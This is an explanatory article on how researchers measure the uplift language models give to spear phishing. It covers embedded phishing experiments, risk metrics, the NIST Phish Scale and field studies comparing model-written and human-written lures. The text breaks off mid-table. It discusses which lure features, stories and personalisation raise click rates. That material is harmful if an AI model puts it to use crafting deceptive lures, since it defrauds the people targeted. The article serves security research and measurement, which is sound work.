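# Measuring how much language models raise the success of spear phishing

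## What a phishing experiment measures and what uplift means

In a phishing attack, the attacker uses a message to pose as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank, employer or colleague, and get the recipient to click a link, log in, pay money or open a file. Email is the classic channel, but attackers also use calls, text messages and QR codes (Shelton, 2026, in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's advice column *Ask a security trainer*). The message, including its sender, story and request, is called the lure.

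A generic phishing lure, such as a notice about an expiring password, goes out unchanged to many people, and its author needs to know almost nothing about them. Spear phishing tailors the lure to one recipient, using facts such as a job title, a current project or a coworker's name. Tailoring used to take an attacker's time, so it made sense mainly against valuable targets. Language models can now research the recipient and write the message for a few cents. How much more often attackers succeed as a result depends on how people behave, so researchers measure it by sending people lures and counting how many fall for them.

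### The parts of an embedded experiment

An embedded phishing experiment sends harmless simulated lures to people's ordinary inboxes and records what they do. One of the earliest had a simple design and took place in spring 2004 at West Point, the United States Military Academy. Its designer describes it in Ferguson (2005), *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*, an article for the education technology association EDUCAUSE.

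A phishing experiment starts with a list of recipients, and every rate it reports is a share of such a list. The West Point team randomly drew four cadets from each of the four year groups in each of 32 companies, which gave 512 people out of about 4,200. Rates from that sample are direct evidence only about cadets, and applying them to anyone else requires further argument.

The lure was an email to the cadets from a fictitious Colonel Robert Melville about a problem with their grade report, sent three weeks before the end of the semester. The email listed his office on the seventh floor of a building that does not have one.

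The lure contains a tracked link to a server that the researchers control. Each recipient gets a slightly different link, so the researchers can tell their clicks apart. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment at a German university, used a random string of 22 characters to distinguish the links, which let the researchers count clicks without naming anyone.

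The link leads to a landing page. At West Point it looked like an ordinary "page not found" error. Some researchers use a login form instead, to see who enters a password. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2007) had the university's login service check the passwords that students entered, so that the team could count valid ones without storing any. Organisations that run such tests as training often use the landing page to teach people who have just fallen for the lure, which is called embedded training.

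The server logs what recipients do. West Point's log recorded who opened the email, who clicked, the time of each visit, and details of the computer and browser. Researchers use such a log to calculate the click rate (the share of recipients who open the link) and, if there is a form, the submission rate (the share who enter credentials or other data). They need a separate record for the report rate (the share who alert their security team), because a person who reports a lure may never click the link.

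A rate also needs a stated denominator. Eggert (2018) reports in *1 in 3 Michigan workers tested opened fake 'phishing' email* that when auditors tested 5,000 randomly selected state employees, nearly a third opened the email, a quarter clicked and almost a fifth entered a user ID and password. The click rate is 25 percent of the people tested, but roughly 75 percent of those who opened the message. If the second figure were compared with another study's click rate for all emails sent, the different denominators alone would produce a large difference.

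The experiment ends with a debriefing, in which the organisers tell people what happened. The West Point cadets who had clicked received an email explaining that they could easily have downloaded spyware, as Bank (2005) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *'Spear Phishing' Tests Educate People About Online Scams*.

A phishing experiment measures only how many of the people tested took a specific action, in response to a specific lure, at a specific time. Timing can matter in ways the organisers do not foresee. Three days before the fake colonel's email, the academy's commandant had sent seniors a genuine one asking them to come in and check their grade reports. Ferguson could check whether this had affected the result only because the experiment also included sophomores and juniors, who had not received the commandant's email. They also clicked at a rate of about 80 percent, so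 he thought it had made little difference.

An experiment's success rate may differ from that of a real attack. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz call an experiment accurate if one can argue that its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real one. Few studies meet that standard. The German university, for example, warned staff that a test was coming, which probably lowered the click rate. It also arranged for the spam filter to let the lures through, which raised the number that people saw.

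### From campus exercise to workplace routine

In 2005, New York State sent mock security notices to nearly 10,000 of its employees. About 15 percent tried to enter their passwords in the first round, and 8 percent interacted with the fake site in the second. Bank called such simulated phishing new and controversial, and mentioned the worry that staff would lose trust in their own security teams. In its list of top threats for 2007, the training organisation SANS advised employers to phish their own workers, and eWeek reported that PhishMe would soon offer this as a commercial service. By 2019, one vendor's *State of the Phish Report* drew on tens of millions of simulated emails from a single year. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* says unannounced exercises are now standard in many sectors. Good measurement was slower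 to become common. Siadati, Palka and colleagues (2017) found that studies of these exercises had mostly used small samples, and that companies had no framework for designing or evaluating their own.

Phishing experiments began to include language models in 2023. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with emails that people had designed using a set of rules called the V-Triad. The control group consisted of phishing emails from online databases. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) used a single tool to research each of 101 volunteers, write and send the email, and score the outcome. The German field experiment, at an institution with 7,741 employees, followed in 2026.

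### Research, writing and scale

*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) did the most to set out the problem, but it did not test any messages on recipients. Hazell had a model condense the Wikipedia pages of British members of parliament elected in 2019 into short biographies, then generated individual messages for more than 600 of the members. His evidence that the messages were convincing is his own reading of them, and he conceded that parts were exaggerated or contrived. He did establish that each message cost less than a cent to generate with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. He had no formal background in cybersecurity, and the main steps took him a few hours.

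Hazell's account separates effects that a single click rate combines. A language model can change an attacker's research, writing, or the number of people they can reach, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

Research produces a public profile, a summary of openly available facts about a recipient that the attacker uses to write the lure. The model has to find the right person and not mix in facts about someone with a similar name. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal paper on the 101 volunteers, reports that the automated profiles were accurate in 88 percent of cases. Errors in the other profiles may make the lures less convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed personalised lures to 180 working adults in an openly disclosed survey. Details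 that matched a participant's role made a message more credible, while wrong or vague ones raised suspicion.

Writing turns the profile into a lure. How much a model helps with this step depends heavily on the attacker. A criminal working in a second language may gain a lot from fluent text, whereas a practised fraudster may only save time. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the writing by giving a person and a model the same profile and comparing their lures. Giving one writer profiles of different quality would instead isolate the effect of the research.

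Scale works differently, because it can raise the number of victims without making any single lure more persuasive:

expected successes = number of lures sent × success rate per lure

Hazell describes SNAP_R, a pre-ChatGPT system for writing phishing tweets that worked six times as fast as a human and got a similar click rate. An experiment comparing click rates would have found almost no advantage, even though SNAP_R's operator could have reached six times as many people in the same time. The German field experiment found a comparable saving on email. An automated lure took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents, while one researched and written by hand took seven minutes.

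Cheap tailoring also changes who is worth attacking. Hazell borrows the security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that an attacker who must spend effort on each target has to be selective and, since wealth and influence are concentrated in few people, will focus on those people. Once the cost per person falls to cents, tailored lures can be profitable against people with much less wealth or influence, who might previously have received only generic lures or nothing. A click rate from a fixed list of recipients doesn't capture that change, because the experimenter has already decided who receives a lure.

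### Uplift and the attacker's alternative

In phishing, uplift is the change in attack success that using a language model causes, compared with what the attacker would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe one attacker sending the same person a first email both with a model and without one, so researchers approximate the missing case, usually with a second group of similar recipients who get lures made in some other way. This comparison is called the counterfactual, and a claim of uplift is only as good as the match between the counterfactual and what a real attacker would do without the model.

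Take an invented case. An attacker who would have sent a generic lure gets 4 clicks from every 100 lures delivered. With a language model tailoring each message, the same attacker gets 10 clicks per 100 from similar people. There are several correct ways to describe the change:

| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 10% − 4% | 6 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 10% ÷ 4% | 2.5 |
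| "Percent better" | (10 − 4) ÷ 4 | 150 percent |
| Fall in the share who do not click | (96 − 90) ÷ 96 | about 6 percent |

The terms come from medicine, where "risk" usually means the risk of falling ill; here it means the risk of clicking. Every row describes the same six extra clicks, but readers would get a very different impression from the headline "AI makes phishing 150 percent more effective" than from "Six more people in a hundred clicked." The wording of a ratio can also confuse readers, because "2.5 times as many clicks" means 10, but "2.5 times more" can be read as 14, the original 4 plus another 10.

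The risk difference is usually more useful than the ratio for estimating harm. If the click rate rises from 4 to 10 percent, the difference is six points, or one extra click for about every 17 lures. The ratio is 2.5, but it would also be 2.5 if clicks rose from 4 to 10 per 1,000 lures, where one extra click takes about 167 lures. The difference, however, doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 50 to 56 percent is also six points, with a ratio of only 1.12. A study that reports both click rates with their denominators lets readers calculate either measure.

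"Uplift" has no settled meaning across AI research, which makes it easy to read too much into a result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the conflicting uses. A paper from the research organisation RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute used it for studies of how bad actors might cause real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. The guidelines also criticise the word for implying a gain, whereas the neutral term "treatment effect" allows for no change or a loss. This matters in phishing research because a badly personalised lure can do worse than a plain one.

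Embedded phishing experiments also differ from the trials those guidelines cover in whom they randomise. In those trials, researchers randomly decide which participants get to use an AI system and then measure how those participants do. A phishing trial of that kind would recruit would-be attackers. Embedded experiments randomise the recipients, and the research team plays the attacker. The experiment therefore compares lures made by one particular team, and estimating how much the same model would help a novice or an organised gang requires a further inference.

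A high click rate alone does not show uplift. About 80 percent of the West Point cadets clicked in 2004, without any language model being involved. The lure worked because cadets act on emails from colonels and worry about their grades. If a model had written the same email twenty years later, an 80 percent click rate would have looked like alarming evidence about AI, even though the model had contributed nothing to it.

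In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make this point more generally about AI models whose weights anyone can download. They call for assessing marginal risk, the risk such models add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. Across seven kinds of misuse, including scams, they found that most past studies had not clearly assessed it. Marginal risk is hard to assess from generated text alone. Hazell, whose work they cite on scams, sent no emails, so there is no success rate for either the model or the alternative.

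Uplift depends on which emails the automated ones are compared with. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54 percent of recipients clicked in the fully automated group, 12 percent in the control group and 54 percent in the group whose emails came from human experts. The automated emails have a risk difference of 42 points and a risk ratio of 4.5 relative to the control emails, but a risk difference of zero relative to the experts' emails. An attacker who would otherwise use experts therefore gains only by saving time and money.

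## Setting the baseline from experiments before language models

Phishing success rates varied widely before anyone used a language model to write lures, sometimes within a single office. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) describes seven exercises at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five went to the same department of about 70 people, who handled orders, invoices and administrative support. In that department, 9.1 percent clicked when the lure was an order confirmation from an unfamiliar computer shop, and 49.3 percent clicked when it was a short note about a safety requirement, apparently from the institute's director.

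The spread is just as wide across the research literature. In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén pooled 48 papers found through database searches in March 2019. The papers contained 145 measurements of the share of recipients who did what a lure asked, whether clicking a link, entering a password or running a file. The average was 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 24 percent.

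That narrow interval describes only the average. When Sommestad and Karlzén grouped the measurements by setting, apparent sender, earlier training, degree of personalisation and requested action, the rates for the groups ranged from 4 to 68 percent. They also calculated an I² of 99.2 percent, which is an estimate of how much of the variation between results was not due to chance in who received the emails.

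This makes 21 percent a poor baseline for any particular experiment. If a researcher sends AI-written lures to one company and 30 percent of the staff click, the nine extra points could come from the model, or the staff might click on 30 percent of competent lures no matter who wrote them.

### What explained the differences

Some of the pooled experiments varied one condition and kept the others roughly constant, and Sommestad and Karlzén used these to calculate risk ratios. Adapting an email to its recipients multiplied the success rate by 1.5, and using an established deceptive tactic, such as an appeal to authority, multiplied it by 2.6. The choice of story had the largest effect, with the better scam succeeding 5.9 times as often as the worse one.

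Sommestad and Karlzén decided which scam in each pair was "better" after seeing the results, so no ratio could be below 1. Chance alone would therefore have pushed the 5.9 average up. Still, some of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. In one experiment they cite, 0.3 percent of students fell for a credit card scam and 37 percent fell for one about course registration. The students had good reason to care about their courses.

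Researchers had mostly looked for explanations in the recipient rather than the message. Of the 140 statistical tests in the pooled papers, 116 concerned traits of the recipient, including personality, age, gender and knowledge of security. Most of those tests found no significant relationship or gave mixed results. Only 16 concerned the message, which is what a language model changes, and one concerned the situation in which people received it.

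### Why the baseline needs the same people and period

Comparing average success rates from different studies can make personalisation look useless and impersonating a trusted sender look counterproductive. Across all the measurements that Sommestad and Karlzén collected, lures from strangers succeeded 36 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for lures from apparently trusted senders. Emails addressed to an individual did no better than generic ones, at 17 percent each.

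The paired comparisons suggest instead that personalisation helps. The most likely explanation is that differences in the studies' recipients, stories and requests hid this benefit. Comparing the click rate of a new AI-written lure with a published rate for human-written ones has the same problem.

Using the same organisation doesn't fully solve the problem, because rates also change over time. Sommestad and Karlzén cite figures from Cofense, a company that runs phishing simulations. An online-order email with an attachment succeeded 4.4 percent of the time in the first quarter of 2018 and 18.4 percent in the second. If Cofense had started using a language model between the two quarters, the model would have seemed to quadruple the success rate. Cofense suggested that the change might reflect who runs the simulations and how often, and people being less alert in busy periods.

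The channel also affects click rates. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Spear Phishing Attacks* (2017), sent more than 1,200 university students a message from a fictitious person with a link to nonexistent party pictures. Twenty percent of those who got the message by email clicked, compared with 42.5 percent of those who got it on Facebook. An experiment that sent AI-written lures as direct messages and human-written ones as emails could find a gap of that size even if the texts were equally persuasive.

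A usable baseline therefore requires sending the comparison lure to similar people through the same channel during the same weeks. Few older studies provide one. Only eight of the 48 papers clearly described a control group, only ten checked whether all their emails had arrived, and none registered its design in advance.

### Rating how hard a lure is to spot

Even with a proper control group, readers need to know how hard the comparison lure was to spot. The NIST Phish Scale is a way of rating this before anyone clicks. NIST developed it for people who run phishing exercises and have to explain to their managers why click rates vary. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the procedure.

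The rater first counts the cues, meaning features of the email that could either give it away or make it more compelling. The guide lists 23 of them in five groups:

- errors, such as spelling mistakes and inconsistencies
- technical indicators, such as link text that hides the real address
- visual presentation, such as a missing or outdated logo
- language and content, such as urgency or a generic greeting
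- common tactics, such as posing as a colleague or boss

Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes make three cues. A single feature can also count under more than one heading. A total of 1 to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many". The scale rates an email with fewer cues as harder to detect.

Next, someone who knows the workplace rates the premise alignment, or how well the email's story fits the recipients and their work. The rater scores each of five elements 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The rater adds the scores for the four elements that make the email more convincing, then subtracts the score for the fifth, which is earlier training or warnings. The result lies between −8 and 32. Alignment is weak up to 10, medium from 11 to 17, and strong from 18. Dawkins and Jacobs say that strong alignment is close to what people usually call spear phishing.

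The two categories together give the difficulty:

| Cues | Strong premise | Medium premise | Weak premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

In an invented example, everyone who works at a museum receives a phishing message that appears to come from the personnel office. It says they will lose their remaining holiday unless they confirm it through a link.

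The email contains twelve cues, which puts it in the "some" category. Two are spelling mistakes. Three more are that the display name hides the sender's real address, the web domain resembles the museum's, and the link text conceals where the link goes. Another three are the lack of a logo, a personal greeting and contact information for the signer. The deadline and the implied threat add two. The last two are that the email imitates a routine work process and that the sender poses as an official department.

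The premise scores might look like this:

| Element | Judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a workplace process | The museum does ask staff to confirm leave, but through its own portal | 4 |
| Relevant to the recipients' work | Everyone takes leave, though it has little to do with their duties | 4 |
| Fits current events | The leave year ends next week | 6 |
| Creates worry about not clicking | Staff could lose days off | 6 |
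| Earlier training or warnings | One general course last year | 4, subtracted |

The total is 4 + 4 + 6 + 6 − 4 = 16, a medium premise. With "some" cues, that makes the lure moderately difficult.

If the sender corrects the two spelling mistakes, greets each person by name and adds contact information, the count drops to eight and the rating rises to very difficult. A language model can easily make edits like these. But the unchanged email would get the same rating if a second rater gave workplace relevance a 6 instead of a 4. Researchers who use the scale to show that two sets of lures are equally hard should therefore have more than one person rate them, without telling the raters which lures came from the model.

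The scale is also hard to apply to personalised lures, because it rates one email for a whole audience, whereas in spear phishing every recipient gets a different premise. The premise may fit one person well because their profile is accurate, but not fit the next at all because the profile describes someone else with the same name. Rating a single example would miss that variation.

### How well the scale predicts clicks

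Steves and colleagues applied an early version of the scale to the seven NIST exercises:

| Lure | Recipients | Cues | Premise | Difficulty | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety note from the director | One department | 7 | Strong | Very | 49.3% |
| Warning about websites visited | One department | 14 | Strong | Very | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | One department | 8 | Strong | Very | 20.5% |
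| New voicemail | One department | 11 | Medium | Moderate | 11.6% |
| Valentine's card | All staff | 13 | Weak | Moderate to least | 11.0% |
| Order confirmation | One department | 18 | Medium | Moderate | 9.1% |
| Security token check | All staff | 12 | Medium | Moderate | 8.7% |

The three lures with the highest rating also got the most clicks, but Steves and colleagues had used the same click rates to set the boundary between "few" and "some" cues, which weakens this support for the ratings. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a more independent check at a financial technology firm, where click rates were 7.0 percent on easy lures and 15.0 percent on hard ones.

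In the NIST exercises, an email's premise seems to have mattered more than the number of cues that it was phishing. The warning about websites had 14 cues and the Valentine's card 13, yet people were four times as likely to click on the warning, which told them they might have broken a rule and could lose their jobs for it. The invoice lure worked on a department that pays invoices and was already on alert after a recent problem with a genuine one. Someone with a good reason to expect an email may overlook cues that would make another person suspicious.

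If that is right, a model that only tidies up the writing might add little. In *Phish Out of Water*, a study with Walmart, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 employees. The click rate was 7.22 percent and the report rate was 16.81 percent. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey suggest that clicking did not differ between the types of cue.

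The finding fits the idea that no particular kind of flaw protects people, and that fixing the spelling would not help an attacker more than fixing the logo. The total number of cues, which the Phish Scale uses, could still matter. Nearly 3,000 employees answered the survey, fewer than 6 percent of those in the study, and people who answer a survey about phishing may pay more attention to email than their colleagues do.

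### What personalisation achieved in 2005

The best-known study of personalised phishing before language models is *Social Phishing*, from Indiana University. In April 2005, Jagatic and colleagues collected public information about friendships from social networking sites. They matched it with the university's address book to make sure every target was a student there, and chose students aged 18 to 24 according to how much they had disclosed about themselves.

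One group of students received an email that appeared to come from a friend. A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. In both cases the link led to a site whose address clearly did not belong to the university, and which asked for the student's university username and password. An attack counted as successful only if the student clicked and then entered a valid login. The *Social Phishing* preprint gives the full counts:

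| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Entered a valid login | Submission rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 349 | 72% | 68–76% |
| A stranger at the university | 94 | 15 | 16% | 9–23% |

The risk difference is 56 percentage points and the risk ratio is 4.5. The ratio is less certain than the difference because the control group was small. A standard calculation from these counts gives a range of about 2.8 to 7.2 for the ratio.

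These are submission rates, so the 72 percent is more remarkable than the 80 percent of West Point cadets who clicked a link, because many people click but don't go on to enter anything. In NIST's security token exercise, 8.7 percent of staff clicked but only 2.1 percent entered any data. At Indiana, some students logged in repeatedly because the site displayed a message that the server was overloaded and they should try again later.

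Jagatic and colleagues had also planned a third group, who would receive a message that a friend had forwarded from several other friends. Because of a coding mistake, the students instead got an email that was addressed to someone else and seemed to come from themselves. Of the 260 who received it, 139 (53 percent) still entered their login. The team left this group out of the main comparison, but the result suggests that familiar names can lead people to act on a message that makes little sense.

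The 72 percent is probably higher than the rate for students in general, because Jagatic and colleagues deliberately picked people who had put a lot of information online. Impersonating a friend would have been harder with targets who had shared less. The baseline of 16 percent may also be high for a stranger, since a university address probably lent the invented sender some credibility. The experiment changed only the sender, so it measured the effect of using a friend's name but did not test whether a text full of personal facts would have worked as well.

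That may be why the effect is so much larger than the average ratio of 1.5 that Sommestad and Karlzén found for adapted emails. Their category included much smaller changes, such as a different greeting. "Personalised" can mean anything from adding the recipient's name to posing as someone they trust, so a study of AI personalisation has to specify which facts the model used and how.

### Where a language model could still add something

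The Indiana result leaves a model little room to improve on the success rate of the best earlier personalisation. Those lures already succeeded with 72 percent of recipients, so even a lure that fooled everybody would have a risk ratio of only 1.4 against them. A model has far more room to reduce the work. Suppose an attacker needs seven minutes to prepare one personalised lure by hand, and could send a generic lure to five people in the same time. At Indiana's rates, the five generic lures would bring in 0.8 logins on average, and the personalised one 0.72. Personalising by hand would therefore be the worse use of the attacker's time unless the target was especially valuable. A model that could do the same job in seconds would remove that disadvantage, even if its lures were no more convincing than handmade ones.

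However, some personalisation already took little effort before language models. Jagatic and colleagues used simple scripts to find students' friends, building a database of tens of thousands of relationships, and remarked that anyone with basic programming skills could do the same. This worked because social networking sites listed friendships in a regular format that a script could copy. A language model can also use facts scattered through ordinary prose, such as a news item about a project or a biography on a staff page, and build a suitable story around them. To find out how much that ability adds, researchers would have to compare the model with both a script that fills names into a template and a person writing each email from scratch.

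## Choosing what to compare the language model with

To measure what a language model adds, an experimenter can vary whether a person or the model writes the lure and whether the lure is generic or personalised, which gives four groups. Czybik and colleagues included all four in the German field experiment, but most studies have only two or three, which limits what they can find out.

### What the four groups show

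Suppose a hospital sends all four kinds of lure to similar members of staff during the same weeks. These hypothetical results are clicks per 100 lures delivered:

| Writer | Generic lure | Personalised lure |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 16 |
| Language model | 5 | 12 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the writer. The model's generic lures get one more click than the human's, but its personalised lures get four fewer. Comparing the columns shows the effect of personalising, which adds 12 clicks for the human and 7 for the model. How much personalising helps therefore depends on who does it, which statisticians call an interaction.

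An attacker who used to write one generic email by hand and now has a model personalise every message goes from 4 clicks to 12. The eight extra clicks are this attacker's uplift, but there is no single correct way to divide them between the change of writer and the tailoring. Switching to the model first would have added 1 click, and tailoring would then have added 7. Tailoring by hand first would have added 12 clicks, and switching to the model would then have lost 4.

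A study with only those two groups can measure the eight clicks but can't show what caused them. The hospital would want to know the cause, because taking staff biographies off the website might help if it was tailoring, but wouldn't if the model simply wrote better generic emails.

*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, compared personalised lures written by an automated system with a generic email based on a real attack. The personalised lures went to 28 computer science students, of whom 8 clicked, and the generic email went to 28 engineering students, of whom 1 clicked. The computer science students had volunteered through a form, while the engineering students came from the university's phishing awareness programme. Maroni credits automated personalisation with the higher click rate, but the emails also had different writers and stories and went to different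 kinds of students, and any of these differences could have contributed.

Researchers leave out personalised lures written by humans more often than any other comparison group. Czybik and colleagues list nine earlier studies of phishing with language models and say that none compared automated spear phishing with spear phishing written by humans. Their list omits Heiding and colleagues' experiment with 101 volunteers, which made that comparison.

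Messages can also be tailored to different degrees. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote messages using four levels of information about the participant. The first level included only the participant's workplace. The second added a name and job title, the third added job responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a shared project. The odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28 percent per level, so they roughly doubled between the first level and the fourth. A design with several levels can show how much each extra piece of research is likely to help an attacker, which a comparison of only generic and personalised lures cannot.

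However, Francia and colleagues let the model choose the sender. Messages from a named person who mentioned a coworker did better than messages from a department, but the model had a coworker's name only at the fourth level. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the sender from that of the additional facts.

### Which human to use

Whether a language model matches humans at spear phishing depends on which human-written emails it is compared with. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44 percent. That looked impressive next to the ordinary phishing emails in the control group, but it was well below the rates of up to 79 percent for emails that people had designed with the V-Triad rules.

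The right comparison depends on which attacker the study is about. Without a language model, a novice might copy an old scam, so a study of novices should compare the model's messages with copied scams. An organised gang may employ good writers, so a study of gangs should compare them with messages written by people of similar skill and experience. Researchers often recruit someone who writes well or knows a lot about phishing, because such people are available and make the test look demanding. If the model matches them, it probably helps a novice a great deal, but the experiment hasn't measured how much.

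The comparison also depends on how much time the human has to write each lure. Czybik and colleagues gave a senior security researcher seven minutes per recipient, which is realistic for someone with a hundred lures to write. A criminal trying to steal a large payment from one finance director could spend days. A longer limit would probably raise the human's click rate and reduce the number of lures sent, so a study should state its limit and say what kind of attacker it represents.

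Both writers also need the same information, or the experiment can't separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the research. IBM's X-Force security team ran into this problem in 2023, when it sent emails written by ChatGPT and by its own staff to more than 800 employees of a healthcare company. The staff's emails did slightly better, and according to The Decoder, IBM said this was because they were more tailored to the company. TechRepublic describes the staff's lead as a "3% better click rate", which could mean three percentage points or a risk ratio of 1.03.

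Some researchers compare the model with real attacks instead of with a human writer. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared model-written emails with 35 spear phishing emails from an archive run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. One group of participants rated three of the model's emails, and another group rated three archived attacks. Each group also rated two harmless emails.

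Archived attacks are real but may not be typical. An attack usually enters an archive because someone recognised it, so archives probably contain too few of the most convincing attacks. An archived spear phishing email was also tailored to someone other than the person now rating it, and may be much less convincing to that person.

### An experiment that changed only the writer

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest test of the writer's effect, which used simulated lures sent to 9,129 employees, including student workers, at the University of Texas at San Antonio. Lateral phishing means phishing from an account inside the organisation, usually one the attacker has taken over.

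A communications professional and GPT-4 received identical instructions for three emails. In one, a supervisor asked a member of staff to fill in something about professional development. Another came from an official university address and invited people to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse. In the third, an unfamiliar colleague offered remote work. Each of the six finished emails went to about 1,500 people. The rates below are shares of everyone who was sent the email:

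| Scenario | Clicked, human's email | Clicked, model's email | Submitted data, human's email | Submitted data, model's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 21.67% | 21.34% | 10.64% | 11.07% |
| Solar eclipse | 6.66% | 10.34% | 2.51% | 4.19% |
| Job offer | 4.47% | 4.84% | 1.18% | 0.93% |
| All three | 10.92% | 12.15% | 4.77% | 5.38% |

Bethany and colleagues conclude that the model's emails were as effective as the professional's. In the supervisor and job offer scenarios, the click rates differed by less than half a percentage point. There was a clear difference only in the eclipse scenario, where recipients were 1.55 times as likely to click in the model's email as in the professional's.

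Part of that advantage came from more recipients opening the model's eclipse email, about 40 percent compared with 36 percent for the human's, perhaps because of the subject line. But 26 percent of those who opened the model's email clicked, compared with 18 percent for the human's, so the body of the email seems to have made a difference too.

The scenario affected the click rate far more than who wrote the email. With both versions combined, about 21.5 percent of people clicked in the supervisor email, 8.4 percent in the eclipse email and 4.7 percent in the job offer. The supervisor email had an advantage because it appeared to come from someone the recipient knew and had reason to obey. Anyone could look up who supervised whom in the university's public directory, so that advantage doesn't reflect either writer's skill.

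A questionnaire supports this reading, although only 34 of the 463 people who had entered data completed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 4.77 for the statement that the university address had influenced their trust, and 3.43 for urgency. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day. These people were responding largely to the sender and the topic, which were the same in both versions.

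### How matching can hide a difference

Bethany and colleagues edited the human's drafts to make them more like the model's. They adjusted the sender, subject matter, degree of personalisation and urgency, while trying to preserve the writing style. They describe the changes as minimal. The purpose was sensible, because without the changes a difference in clicks might have come from, for example, one email having a tighter deadline.

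But deciding how much pressure to apply, or which personal detail to mention, is part of a phisher's skill. If the professional's original deadline was more or less persuasive than GPT-4's, the editing removed that difference and probably made the two click rates more alike. A university committee then reviewed all the emails and could ask for further changes, which may have narrowed the gap again.

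The instructions had also fixed the three stories. Sommestad and Karlzén found in their meta-analysis that the choice of story had the strongest influence on success, so the San Antonio experiment held that influence constant and compared the wording. Its result is good evidence that GPT-4 could write up a given scam about as well as one communications professional, but much weaker evidence about which of them would have thought of the better scam.

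Researchers could have a person and a model each write two emails, one based on a fixed story and one based on a story of their own choice, and edit them only to remove anything harmful. Comparing the fixed-story emails would show the effect of wording. Comparing the other two would show the combined effect of wording and judgement, which is closer to what an attacker gains or loses by giving the job to a model.

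### What happens when the stories differ

Letting the story vary by accident is worse than fixing it. Weinz and colleagues (2025), whose work Czybik and colleagues include in their list, tested lures at three companies based mainly in central Europe. One lure, designed by the researchers, warned that the recipient's account was blocked until they set up an additional login check. For the other, ChatGPT used public information about the company to write an invitation to a staff survey. The rates here are shares of the people who opened the email:

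| Company | Clicked, account warning | Clicked, model's survey invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitality, 50–250 employees | 2 of 9 (22.2%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Finance, about 1,500 employees | 12 of 312 (3.8%) | 125 of 397 (31.5%) |
| Manufacturing, over 30,000 employees | 936 of 11,538 (8.1%) | 499 of 11,025 (4.5%) |

At the finance company, the model's email was about eight times as successful as the warning, but at the manufacturer it was about half as successful. The emails' topics may explain this difference, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is better at deceiving finance staff. Weinz and colleagues suggest that the finance staff ignored the warning because they already used the login check it asked them to set up. At the manufacturer, a multinational with a varied workforce, people may have cared less about a company survey.

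Pooling the three companies' results would make the comparison worse. Overall, 8.0 percent of those who opened the warning clicked, compared with 5.5 percent for the model's email, so the model's email appears less effective. This is because more than 95 percent of the people who opened either email were at the manufacturer, whose result outweighs the opposite result at the other two companies.

Weinz and colleagues chose not to test the difference between the emails statistically, because too many things varied at once. Their study shows that a free model could produce a lure that worked, since 243 employees of the manufacturer submitted their credentials, but not whether a person would have written a more effective one with the same survey story.

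Personalisation makes stories harder to match, because a good personalised lure may need a different story for each recipient. Researchers can give both writers the same list of permitted senders and types of request, then record which ones they choose. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) likewise treats scenario, difficulty and whether a lure is generic or personalised as separate dimensions, and examines them across several organisations.

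### One email or many

A study with many recipients can look more informative about writers than it is. At San Antonio, more than 4,000 people received emails by each writer, but each writer wrote only three. We can learn a lot from the click rates about those six emails, but less about what the same writers would produce next time.

A simple formula shows the problem. It gives the standard error of the difference between two writers' click rates, which is roughly how far the measured difference is likely to be from the true one by chance:

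standard error = √(2 × (τ² ÷ k + p(1 − p) ÷ n))

Here *n* is the number of recipients per writer, *p* is the click rate, *k* is the number of different emails per writer, and τ (tau) is how much the true click rate varies between emails by the same writer.

Take 4,500 recipients per writer and a click rate of 11 percent. If every email by a given writer were equally persuasive, τ would be zero and the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points. Now suppose instead that τ is 3 points:

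| Different emails per writer | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points |
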